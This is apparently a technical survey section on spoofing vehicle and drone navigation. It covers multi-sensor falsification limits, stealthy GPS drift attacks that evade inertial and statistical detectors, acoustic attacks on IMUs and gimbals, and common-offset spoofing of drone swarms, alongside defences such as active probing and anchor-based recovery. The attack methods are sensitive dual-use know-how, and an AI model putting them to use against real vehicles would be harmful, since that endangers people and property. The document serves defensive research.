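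## When the attacker falsifies several sensors or imitates the vehicle's motion

The defences described so far assume that the attacker has not falsified every sensor, and that false satellite positions will disagree with what the remaining sensors measure. Neither assumption always holds.

### Three positions, two of them false

Suppose a car has three independent sources of absolute position: a satellite receiver, a LiDAR matched to a map and a camera that recognises mapped landmarks. The car's true position along a line is 0 metres, and spoofing moves the satellite position to 10. The LiDAR gives 0.2 and the camera −0.3, so software that takes the middle value gets 0.2 and can discard the satellite position. If the attacker also moves the LiDAR position to 10.1, the middle value becomes 10, and the software discards the camera's correct position because the two false ones nearly agree.

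Changing the rule for combining the three readings cannot solve this, because the software would receive the same readings if the car really were at 10 metres and the camera were faulty. Comparing drones in a swarm also fails if they all share the same error. In Apollo, one false source was enough because the take-over effect made the filter reject its correct LiDAR readings.

### How many false sensors software can correct

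Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, derived a general limit for linear systems. In their model, the state $\mathbf{x}$ evolves by itself and $p$ sensors measure it:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = A\mathbf{x}_t, \qquad \mathbf{y}_t = C\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{e}_t$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ contains whatever the attacker adds to the readings. It is zero for genuine sensors and can take any value for up to $q$ false ones. The same sensors stay false throughout, but the software does not know which they are. After $T$ sets of readings, it can always recover the true state if and only if every nonzero difference $\mathbf{z}$ between two possible states satisfies

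$$\left|\operatorname{supp}(C\mathbf{z}) \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA\mathbf{z}) \cup \dots \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}\mathbf{z})\right| > 2q$$

Here $\operatorname{supp}$ is the set of sensors whose readings differ between two states. For any two different states, this set must contain more than $2q$ sensors.

The proof works like the example of the three positions. Suppose only two sensors respond to the difference between state $a$ and state $b$, and the attacker controls one of them. If the true state is $a$, the attacker can make that sensor report $b$ while the other correctly reports $a$. The software would get the same two readings if the true state were $b$ and the attacker had made the other sensor report $a$.

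Software therefore cannot correct false readings from half or more of its sensors. It can correct at most one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all combinations of $A$ and $C$ reach this maximum, and that collecting more sets of readings than the state has variables does not raise the maximum.

Vehicles often cannot correct the maximum number of false sensors because many of their sensors measure only motion. In a car with a satellite receiver, a map-matched LiDAR, an IMU, wheel sensors and visual odometry, only the receiver and the LiDAR respond to a constant shift in position. Correcting $q$ false sensors requires more than $2q$ sensors that respond to the error, so the software can detect that these two disagree but cannot determine which is wrong. It would need a third absolute reference to correct one false position,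 whereas five sensors could correct two false ones if all five responded to the shift. The wheel sensors and camera also respond to differences in speed, so the software has a better chance of identifying the false source while the false position is drifting than after it has stopped.

The limit ignores noise, which can hide a small error even when enough sensors are genuine. Finding the false sensors also requires a search for the smallest set that could explain the readings. A vehicle with five sensors has only 32 combinations to check, but the search becomes impractical for large systems such as power grids. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that may correct fewer errors.

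### False positions that follow the vehicle's real motion

*Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* (Jung and Yoon, December 2025) tested whether an attacker who measures the vehicle's motion could pass an inertial check. Jung and Yoon had both worked on the simulated drone collisions described earlier. In this study they used two hardware autopilot boards running PX4, one as the target and one as the attacker's device.

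The two boards moved together, so the attacker's IMU sensed nearly the same motion as the target's. The attacker's device added a false displacement to this motion and accounted for the effect of its earlier false positions on the target's estimate. Because transmitting false GPS signals is illegal, Jung and Yoon sent the false positions over an ordinary telemetry radio link and modified the software so that the target treated them as GPS readings.

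With the full method, PX4's test ratio never rose above 0.014, compared with a limit of 1, and it stayed below 0.5 when the researchers added a large false displacement. Copying the motion alone worked at first, but errors from the two IMUs accumulated until the ratio went well above 1. The ratio also stayed below 1 with a fixed false position, according to Jung and Yoon, because the target's estimate kept moving towards that position. However, the false position produced a large cumulative error that a CUSUM-style test could detect.

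The false positions may have matched the filter's predictions too well. With a gate of five standard deviations, a ratio of 0.014 means every false position lay within about 0.6 standard deviations of the prediction. Genuine readings fall that close about 45 per cent of the time, so ten in a row would happen about once in 3,200 tries. A test for suspiciously good agreement might catch this version of the attack if the filter's noise settings were accurate, but an attacker could respond by adding noise to the false positions.

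The attacker needs physical access to the vehicle beforehand because the device has to travel on it. The experiment took place on autopilot boards rather than in flight. It also bypassed the receiver, so it does not show whether forged radio signals could deliver such precise positions. The check that failed used only inertial data, with no absolute reference.

### A drift that no detector can reliably find

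A different detector might catch an attack that passes PX4's check. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, therefore defined stealth against every possible detector. An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector can ever achieve

$$p_{\text{detection}} - p_{\text{false alarm}} > \epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a detector that raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal flights detects at most 6 per cent of attacked ones, barely better than guessing.

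They proved that such attacks can push a system arbitrarily far from its course if the system is stable with its controller running, but small differences in its state grow without limit when the control inputs are fixed in advance. A quadcopter can meet both conditions. In this theorem, the attacker falsifies every sensor and knows the system's equations, true state and control inputs. In simulation, a hovering drone drifted 20 metres in 50 seconds. In another simulation, of a pole balanced on a cart, the detectors worked better when the attacker estimated the true state poorly.

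Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024), in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, removed most of these requirements. Their attacker falsifies only the GPS position, leaves the IMU alone and knows neither the drone's equations nor its state. The remaining condition is incremental exponential stability. Take two copies of the controlled drone that start in different states $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ but experience the same wind, noise and commands $d$. The difference between them must shrink at least exponentially:

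$$\lVert \mathbf{x}(t,\xi_1,d) - \mathbf{x}(t,\xi_2,d) \rVert \le \kappa\,\lVert \xi_1 - \xi_2 \rVert\,\lambda^{-t}, \qquad \kappa, \lambda > 1$$

The attack subtracts a steadily growing offset from the true position $\mathbf{p}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{p}}(t) = \mathbf{p}(t) - \mathbf{c}\,t$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the constant velocity of the drift. The drone's apparent flight has the same acceleration, tilt and rotation as its real flight, so the IMU readings fit both. The apparent flight looks normal except for a small error in its initial velocity, which a stable controller soon corrects. The controller keeps the apparent flight on course while the real drone moves away from it at velocity $\mathbf{c}$.

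All the statistical evidence of the attack comes from that initial disturbance. However long the attack lasts, the total evidence stays below a limit proportional to $\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2$. For slow drifts, the upper bound on a detector's advantage is therefore roughly proportional to $\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert$. Halving the drift speed halves this bound but doubles the time needed to reach a given deviation.

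In a simulated flight around a square with sides of 100 metres, an attack that caused a drift of a few centimetres per second left the drone 10 metres from its intended endpoint, while the fused estimate showed it on course. Across 5,000 runs, a chi-squared test and a CUSUM test raised alarms about as often with the attack as without it.

The theorem also applies to neural networks, so a detector that receives only GPS positions and these IMU readings cannot reliably find a slow enough drift, however much training data it has. Khazraei and colleagues assume the stability condition rather than prove it for their simulated drone, but good autopilots are designed to recover from disturbances. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) studied the same kind of attack earlier and found that systems that return to normal faster more easily meet its conditions for a stealthy attack.

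Measuring speed over the ground would distinguish the two flights, because their speeds differ. But at a flight speed of 10 metres per second, visual odometry with a 1 per cent error is uncertain by 0.1 metres per second, enough to hide a drift of a few centimetres per second. Only an absolute reference limits the total error. Air resistance also differs between the two flights, but at such low drift speeds the effect would resemble that of a very light breeze.

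Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *SSD* that the drone's manoeuvres increase the position error caused by spoofing and make false velocities harder to detect, much as acceleration made Apollo more vulnerable. Their attack evaded three detectors but required knowledge of the navigation algorithm and its settings.

### Attacks on the sensors used for checking

A fusion system's other sensors may not be genuine either. Small accelerometers and gyroscopes contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound near its natural frequency makes the mass vibrate. *Siren Song* (2025) models the resulting measurement as

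$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A_0\,s_a(t)$$

where $s(t)$ is the true acceleration, $s_a(t)$ is the false acceleration from the sound and $A_0$ describes how much the sound weakens on the way. The vibration is too fast to resemble ordinary motion, but imperfections in the sensor's amplifier or sampling can turn it into an apparently steady acceleration. A false acceleration of 0.1 m/s² moves a filter's predicted position by 5 metres in ten seconds. The filter may then reject correct satellite positions because they disagree with the false prediction.

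Researchers have known of this weakness for years. *Banshee* (2026) lists older sound attacks on a toy car, a smartphone and drone controllers, including one that affected a drone controller's position estimate. In 2025, *Siren Song* extended the method to virtual and augmented reality headsets, where false accelerations disturbed the estimated position and orientation of the user's head.

*Banshee* used sound to tilt the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. In real-world tests on a commercial drone, this made the visual tracking software lose its target or follow the wrong one. The study did not test navigation, but a drone that matches ground images to a map could face a similar problem. With the camera pointing straight down from 50 metres, an unnoticed tilt of 5° would shift the centre of the image by 4.4 metres on the ground. Sound can affect both the camera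 and the IMU, even though they work on different physical principles.

Distance limits these attacks. The survey *SoK* (2025) gives 7.7 metres as the longest range at which anyone had demonstrated an acoustic attack on a sensor other than a microphone. At that range an attacker could threaten a parked car or a hovering drone, but attacking a fast-moving vehicle would be much less practical. An attacker with access to a drone's internal wiring would not need sound. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which malicious messages suspended the IMU's updates and stalled the Kalman filter.

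Visual odometry can also be fooled, because it assumes that most of the points it tracks belong to a stationary scene. If a lorry fills the camera's view and moves forward, the software may estimate that its own vehicle is moving backward. A printed patch could exploit the software's dependence on image features, especially when a neural network estimates the motion. An IMU can expose a sudden false movement, but a gradual one may stay within the IMU's drift.

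The 3D-printed objects mentioned in the section on ships can fool a camera and a LiDAR at the same time. They make the sensors miss or misidentify an obstacle, which is a different failure from a wrong position. To shift a car's estimated position, an object would have to change how the whole scene fits the map, and by the same amount in both sensors. The laser attacks described earlier shifted only the position estimated from LiDAR. An attacker who combined one with satellite spoofing could falsify two of the three positions in the opening example.

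### Making a hidden attack visible

All the detectors above rely on the attacker making a mistake. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, September 2026) proposes making the vehicle move in ways the attacker does not expect. The controller adds small commands, called probes, to its normal ones. The resulting motion shows up in genuine sensor readings but not in readings the attacker calculated from the expected motion.

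The method describes uncertainty with zonotopes, sets that bound the possible states. A zonotope has a centre $\mathbf{c}$ and a matrix $H$ whose columns, the generators, give the directions in which the state may vary:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\mathbf{c} + H\mathbf{z} \;:\; -1 \le z_i \le 1\}$$

In one dimension, a zonotope is an interval, such as 100 plus or minus 2 metres. In two dimensions, two generators in different directions make a parallelogram, and a third can make it a hexagon. Zonotopes are convenient because adding independent uncertainties only requires combining their lists of generators. A zonotope sets a hard limit on errors, whereas a covariance matrix describes how likely different errors are.

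At each step, the software uses the trusted sensors and the vehicle's equations of motion to calculate a zonotope of possible states. It converts this into the set of readings a suspect sensor could produce if it were genuine. A reading outside the set shows that the sensor is false, provided the noise limits are correct and the trusted sensors are genuine.

The software also predicts the readings the attacker would report and chooses probes that separate them from the possible genuine readings. It measures the separation as the factor $\delta$ by which both zonotopes would have to grow or shrink around their centres to just touch. If $\delta$ is above 1, the zonotopes do not overlap. For two intervals with centres 3 metres apart, each extending 1 metre either side, $\delta$ is 1.5.

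### The simulated drone and the cost of probing

Tian and colleagues simulated a drone on a helical path with GNSS, LiDAR, an IMU and a barometer. The attacker falsified GNSS and LiDAR together, and the drone left its path without triggering a chi-squared detector. The software treated both sensors as suspect and tested whether GNSS, LiDAR or both were false. This probing could last at most five seconds.

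| Attack strength (study's own scale) | Time to expose GNSS | Time to expose LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 s | 4.6 s |
| 0.9 | 0.7 s | 1.4 s |

The stronger attack was easier to expose because its readings moved away from the possible ones faster. At the lower strength, the software identified the false LiDAR only 0.4 seconds before the time limit, and a weaker attack might well have escaped detection. Tian and colleagues do not report how long the same test would have taken without probes, so it is hard to judge how much the probes contributed.

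Each probe could add an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² along each axis, about a fifth of gravity. The team chose this limit from a calculated range of 1.47 to 2.94 m/s². Below that range, the method could not guarantee to separate all the possibilities, and above it, a suitable sequence of probes was certain to exist. At 2 m/s², success was possible but not guaranteed. An uncorrected acceleration of this size in one direction would move the drone 1 metre in the first second and 25 metres in five. The real deviation should be smaller because the probes change direction and the controller counteracts part of their effect, but the study does not report it.

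A drone over open ground probably has room for such movements. A car has less room, since a sideways deviation of 0.3 metres can put it on the lane line of a narrow road. It could vary its speed instead, but that would mainly test its position along the road. The software must also decide when to start probing. In the simulation, it started probing just as the attack began, after the detector's output had looked suspicious. If an attack gave no such sign, a vehicle would have to probe at regular intervals.

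Probing is also better suited to an attacker who replaces the readings with a prediction than to one who shifts genuine readings. The simulated attacker knew the drone's equations and normal controller but did not include the probes in its calculations. The drift in Khazraei and colleagues' theorem instead adds an offset to the true position, so the drone's response to each probe appears in the false readings too. A device on board, like the one Jung and Yoon tested, would sense the probes directly.

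The method can identify two false position sources because it assumes that the IMU and barometer are genuine. Neither measures horizontal position, so once the drone rejects GNSS and LiDAR, it must navigate without an absolute reference. The simulated IMU was also unusually useful because it reported velocity instead of acceleration, with noise of 0.08 metres per second. If sound had biased this IMU, the software could have classed correct GNSS and LiDAR readings as false.

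## Drone swarms that share a common position error

Drones that fly as a swarm can check their satellite positions against one another. Each drone reports its position and measures its distance to the others by radio, and a false position usually makes the reported positions disagree with the measured distances. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, showed that this check cannot detect an attack that shifts every drone's position by the same amount, however many drones take part. They also showed how a few drones with an absolute reference can restore the positions of the whole swarm. All their results come from simulation, without radio signals or real aircraft.

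### Comparing reported and measured distances

Ultra-wideband radio measures the distance between two drones by timing very short pulses, and false satellite signals do not affect it. Mykytyn and colleagues (2023), in *GPS-Spoofing Attack Detection Mechanism for UAV Swarms*, use the simplest form of the check, which raises an alarm when

$$\bigl|\,\lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j \rVert - d_{ij}\,\bigr| > \theta$$

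Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the position that drone $i$ reports, $d_{ij}$ is the measured distance between drones $i$ and $j$, and $\theta$ is a threshold. Suppose two drones are 5 metres apart, at (0, 0) and (3, 4). If spoofing moves the first drone's reported position to (10, 0), the distance between the reported positions becomes 8.1 metres, while the radio still measures 5 metres.

One mismatch does not show which of the two drones is wrong. Dev, Madhwal and colleagues (2025), in *SwarmRaft*, therefore hold a vote. A leader collects all the reports and compares every pair of drones. Each pair whose reported and measured distances agree counts in favour of both drones, and each pair that disagrees counts against both. If a drone's total is negative, the leader recalculates its position from its distances to the drones that passed:

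$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_j \left(\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{z}_j \rVert - d_{ij}\right)^2$$

In simulations where the attacker falsified just under half of the positions, the average error after this correction fell from about 19 metres to 0.28 metres as the swarm grew. Adding drones therefore reduces the error, as long as most of them report correct positions.

If most drones in the swarm share the same false offset, the vote favours the false positions. In a swarm of eight with five spoofed drones, each spoofed drone agrees with four others and disagrees with three, so it passes. Each genuine drone agrees with only two others and disagrees with five, so the leader would replace its correct position with a false one. Dev and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that fewer than half of the satellite receivers are wrong. *Drones in Distress* (2019) describes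 a defence that assumes an attacker can target only one drone at a time.

*Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that checks the whole swarm at once by searching for a set of positions that fits all the reports and measured distances within set tolerances. If none exists, at least one drone must have misreported its position. Bi, Li and colleagues tested the method in simulation against hostile drones that sent false positions, separately or in coordinated groups.

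### Why a common offset leaves the distances unchanged

Suppose an attacker adds the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to every reported position. For any detector $f$ that uses only differences between positions and measured distances,

$$(\mathbf{z}_i + \mathbf{c}) - (\mathbf{z}_j + \mathbf{c}) = \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j$$

$$f\bigl(\{(\mathbf{z}_i + \mathbf{c}) - (\mathbf{z}_j + \mathbf{c})\}, \{d_{ij}\}\bigr) = f\bigl(\{\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_j\}, \{d_{ij}\}\bigr)$$

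The detector gives the same output with and without the attack. The false positions make the drones fly off course, but they all move by the same amount, so the measured distances between them also stay the same.

Adding drones does not help detect a position offset that the whole swarm shares. Eight drones have 28 distances between them and 128 drones have 8,128, but the offset changes none of them. The distances determine the swarm's shape, as three side lengths determine a triangle's, but not its location. A neural network trained on the same distances has the same limit.

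Park and Yoo reproduced Bi and colleagues' detector and tested it on common drifts of 5 to 20 centimetres per second. They set it to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of normal runs, and it flagged one of 60 attacked runs, or 1.7 per cent. With only 60 runs, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is consistent with the proof, which is the stronger evidence.

### When the offsets are not quite equal

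The proof holds only if every drone has exactly the same offset. Small differences between the offsets distort the apparent formation, and a larger swarm makes this distortion easier to detect. In Park and Yoo's simulations, the distance check could detect an apparent stretching of 0.2 per cent per second with eight drones and 0.05 per cent per second with 32.

A real attack might still be accurate enough to pass the distance check. Park and Yoo scaled the mismatch from an earlier hardware experiment to drones 5 metres apart and got a few millimetres. The check then flagged 7 per cent of attacks, about its false-alarm rate. This scaling may understate the mismatch. The two receivers in that experiment were about 10 metres apart and their measured separation was wrong by 0.97 metres on average, so the mismatch for drones 5 metres apart might be closer to half a metre. That is about 100 times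 the simulated value, but the distance check still failed to detect mismatches of that size.

The raw satellite measurements contain more information than the positions computed from them. In a follow-up from November 2026, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, Park and Yoo point out that an exactly equal shift would require signal sources as far away as the satellites. A nearer source produces a noticeably curved wavefront. If the source is at distance $D$, a drone that is $q$ metres from the centre of the swarm, at right angles to the signal's direction, receives the signal after an extra path of about

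$$\frac{q^2}{2D}$$

For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a source 5 kilometres away, the difference between drones is 20 centimetres. The attacker can delay a signal for the whole swarm but cannot remove this difference.

In simulations of that case with 16 drones, the new test detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second windows in straight flight. It detected the attack in every window when the formation turned and the receivers measured Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion, very precisely. A check based on positions detected the attack in at most 5 per cent of windows. These figures assume that receiver noise changes randomly from one reading to the next. When the noise persisted for two seconds or more, detection in straight flight fell to 12 per cent or less, but the test still detected every attack when the formation turned and the receivers were very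 precise. Park and Yoo note that the test shows that a source is too close but doesn't give the swarm's true position.

### An alarm from each drone's inertial sensors

Each drone also has an IMU, which the proof does not cover. Park and Yoo tested this defence by running the open-source autopilot ArduPilot in simulation and afterwards examining the smoothed innovations of each drone's Kalman filter. This monitor raised an alarm in all 20 attacked runs at each drift rate tested (2, 5, 10 and 20 centimetres per second), but the autopilot's own gate never raised one.

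The monitor also raised one false alarm in ten clean runs of about 90 seconds each, or roughly four an hour. With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent of runs. A swarm could probably do better than a single drone by averaging its drones' innovations. With eight drones, this would cut independent noise by a factor of about 2.8 without reducing the effect of a common offset.

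At 0.25 and 0.5 centimetres per second, the monitor flagged only one attacked run in ten, no more than in clean flight. This fits the theory that no inertial check can detect a slow enough drift. Such a drift takes time to do harm, since 0.5 centimetres per second adds up to 1.5 metres in five minutes and 9 metres in half an hour. A swarm can detect faster drifts without any absolute reference.

The alarm does not reveal the true position, however. By the time it sounds, each filter's estimate has already followed the false positions, and the IMU cannot correct it. Measured distances to neighbours can slow the IMU's drift. In tests reported in *Towards Effective Swarm-Based GPS Spoofing Detection in Disadvantaged Platforms*, adding an IMU to distances estimated from signal strength reduced the 90th-percentile error from 174 to 26 metres. But if the neighbours share the false offset, using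 their positions to correct a drone brings the offset back. *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms* identifies this gap between detecting an attack and responding to it as a critical weakness of current defences.

### Restoring detection with an absolute reference

Some drones in a swarm can carry an absolute position reference, which Park and Yoo call an anchor. An anchor could be a camera that recognises mapped landmarks or a radio that measures its position from fixed beacons. Park and Yoo's detector computes the typical gap between the satellite position and the anchor position. A position error shared by the whole swarm appears in full in this gap.

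The table shows how often each detector scored an attacked run higher than a normal one, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Four of the eight simulated drones had anchors. The second row uses a simplified version of Bi and colleagues' method.

| Detector | 2 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance check | 56% | 49% | 48% |
| Feasibility test | 54% | 49% | 48% |
| Anchors alone | 73% | 100% | 100% |
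| Anchors and measured distances | 84% | 100% | 100% |

*Graphic Neural Network based GPS Spoofing Detection for Cellular-Connected UAV swarm* (Dang, Karakoc and Jäntti, 2023) distinguishes attacks that break up a formation from attacks that move it as a whole. Its neural network compares the layout implied by satellite positions with the layout implied by the strength of radio links. One link goes to a base station at a known location, which provides an absolute reference. In simulation, the network was more than 90 per cent accurate with ten drones. The network treated only average errors above a chosen tolerance of 10 to 30 metres as spoofing, so these results do not cover smaller offsets.

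### The slowest drift the reference can expose

References can drift too, for example when a camera's estimate of its position relative to the landmarks gradually becomes less accurate. Let $\gamma$ be the reference's maximum drift rate, $v$ the rate of the attack, $t_s$ the attack's start time and $T$ the duration of the flight.

In a flight without an attack, the gap between the satellite and reference positions can reach $\gamma T$, so the alarm threshold has to be at least that high. In the worst case for detection, the reference drifts in the same direction as the false position and hides part of the error. The gap at the end of the flight is then $v(T-t_s) - \gamma T$, and the alarm sounds only if

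$$v(T - t_s) - \gamma T > \gamma T$$

Solving for $v$ gives the smallest detectable drift rate:

$$v^* = \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}$$

Multiplying $v^*$ by the duration of the attack, $T - t_s$, gives a hidden error of $2\gamma T$. Ignoring noise, an attacker who drifts at a constant rate can hide twice the distance the reference could drift over the whole flight, regardless of when the attack starts. The factor of two arises because the reference's drift both raises the threshold and hides part of the attack.

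Park and Yoo's simulated flights lasted 80 seconds, with the attack starting after 20, so the formula predicts $2.67\gamma$. Their measurements gave

$$v^* \approx 2.66\,\gamma + 1.3 \text{ cm/s}$$

The extra 1.3 centimetres per second probably comes from random noise in the reference, which remains even when the reference does not drift. The slopes agree almost perfectly, but the fit uses only five drift rates and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.09 to 3.23.

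| Drift of the reference | Smallest detectable attack | Hidden error after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm/s | 1.3 cm/s | 4 m |
| 0.5 cm/s | 2.6 cm/s | 8 m |
| 1 cm/s | 4.0 cm/s | 12 m |
| 2 cm/s | 6.6 cm/s | 20 m |

The last column extrapolates the 80-second results to a much longer attack and may be somewhat too high, because noise probably hides a roughly fixed distance rather than a fixed rate. Over the 60 seconds of the simulated attack, 1.3 centimetres per second comes to 0.8 metres. Adding only that distance to the 8 metres caused by a reference drifting at 1 centimetre per second gives about 9 metres instead of 12.

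*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) reports that most defences for single drones ignore offsets of up to 10 metres because they look like ordinary GPS error. A hidden error of 9 to 12 metres is therefore close to what many designs already tolerate. It may do little harm over open ground, but it matters when a swarm has to pass 5 metres from a building.

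The formula applies to a steady drift and a detector that uses only the current gap. Detectors that track how the gap changes over time can do better, and so can swarms with several kinds of reference. In one simulation, adding clean references lowered the limit from 10 to 6 centimetres per second.

### Recovering the true positions

To find where the swarm really is, Park and Yoo combine the measured distances with the anchor positions in three steps:

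1. A method called multidimensional scaling turns the table of distances into a set of points $\mathbf{y}_i$ with the right shape but an arbitrary location and orientation.
2. The software finds the rotation or reflection $R$ and the shift $\mathbf{t}$ that best place those points on the trusted anchor positions $\mathbf{a}_i$.
3. It applies the same rotation and shift to every drone, including those without an anchor.

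The second step minimises

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \lVert R\,\mathbf{y}_i + \mathbf{t} - \mathbf{a}_i \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of trusted anchors. To find that set, the software tries every group of three anchors and keeps the placement that agrees with the most anchors to within 1.5 metres.

In the main test, eight simulated drones ran ArduPilot software and four of them had anchors. A common drift moved the swarm about 10.1 metres off course. Over 20 runs, the median error after recovery was 0.33 metres for the drones with anchors and 0.39 metres for those without. Passing the position on through the measured distances therefore reduced accuracy very little.

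A second test replaced the artificial anchor readings with positions computed from rendered camera images of coloured landmarks. The median error for drones without anchors was 7.1 centimetres over five runs. This test was easier because the drift was only 3.2 metres. The cameras worked well only within about 4 metres, beyond which the landmarks left the picture, so a 10-metre drift would have taken the drones out of range.

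Recovery also worked at drift rates that the inertial monitor missed. In 400-second flights with drifts of up to 1 centimetre per second, the error reached 3.6 metres in the reported positions but stayed within about half a metre in the recovered positions at every rate. In a simulated swarm of 16, measuring about 35 per cent of the distances between drones was enough to keep the error below half a metre.

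### When the references fail

If the reference drifts at about half the rate of the attack and in the same direction, a detector that looks only at the current gap can miss the attack completely. Park and Yoo's software therefore also fits a line with a bend to the gap over time:

$$r(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + v\,\max(0,\; t - t_s)$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the reference's own drift, and the bend at $t_s$ marks the start of the attack. When the software had at least ten seconds of data from before the attack, it estimated the attack's start to within 0.4 to 3.4 seconds on average and its rate to within 0.2 to 0.5 centimetres per second. With less data, the error in the rate rose to about 10 centimetres per second. If the attack and the drift begin together and grow in the same way, there is no bend, and these measurements cannot separate them. A swarm that takes off during an attack could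 be close to this case, because it has no data from before the attack.

Several anchors offer little protection if they fail together, for instance because their cameras all use the same wrong map. In simulation, detection fell from 100 to 17 per cent when 10 per cent of failures were shared. A map error that shifts every anchor equally produces the same gap as a common satellite offset, but adding one reference of a different kind let the software identify the cause in all 40 trials.

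One anchor is enough to detect a common shift, but recovering every position takes at least three that are not in a straight line, because otherwise the swarm's mirror image fits the anchors equally well. With only three anchors, the error for distant drones grew from 14.5 to 37.2 metres as the swarm expanded from 16 to 128 drones. A large swarm therefore needs more anchors, but recovery then takes longer. With 64 drones, each calculation took 139 milliseconds, too slow for the ten updates a second that Park and Yoo wanted.

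An attacker may also falsify the anchors themselves. To reject $f$ false anchors, the swarm needs at least

$$m \ge \max(2f+1,\; f+3)$$

anchors in total, so one false anchor requires four and two require five. In the ArduPilot simulations, the recovery error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors were false and 2.27 metres when half were. At that point the honest anchors no longer outnumber the false ones, and adding drones without anchors does not change the balance.
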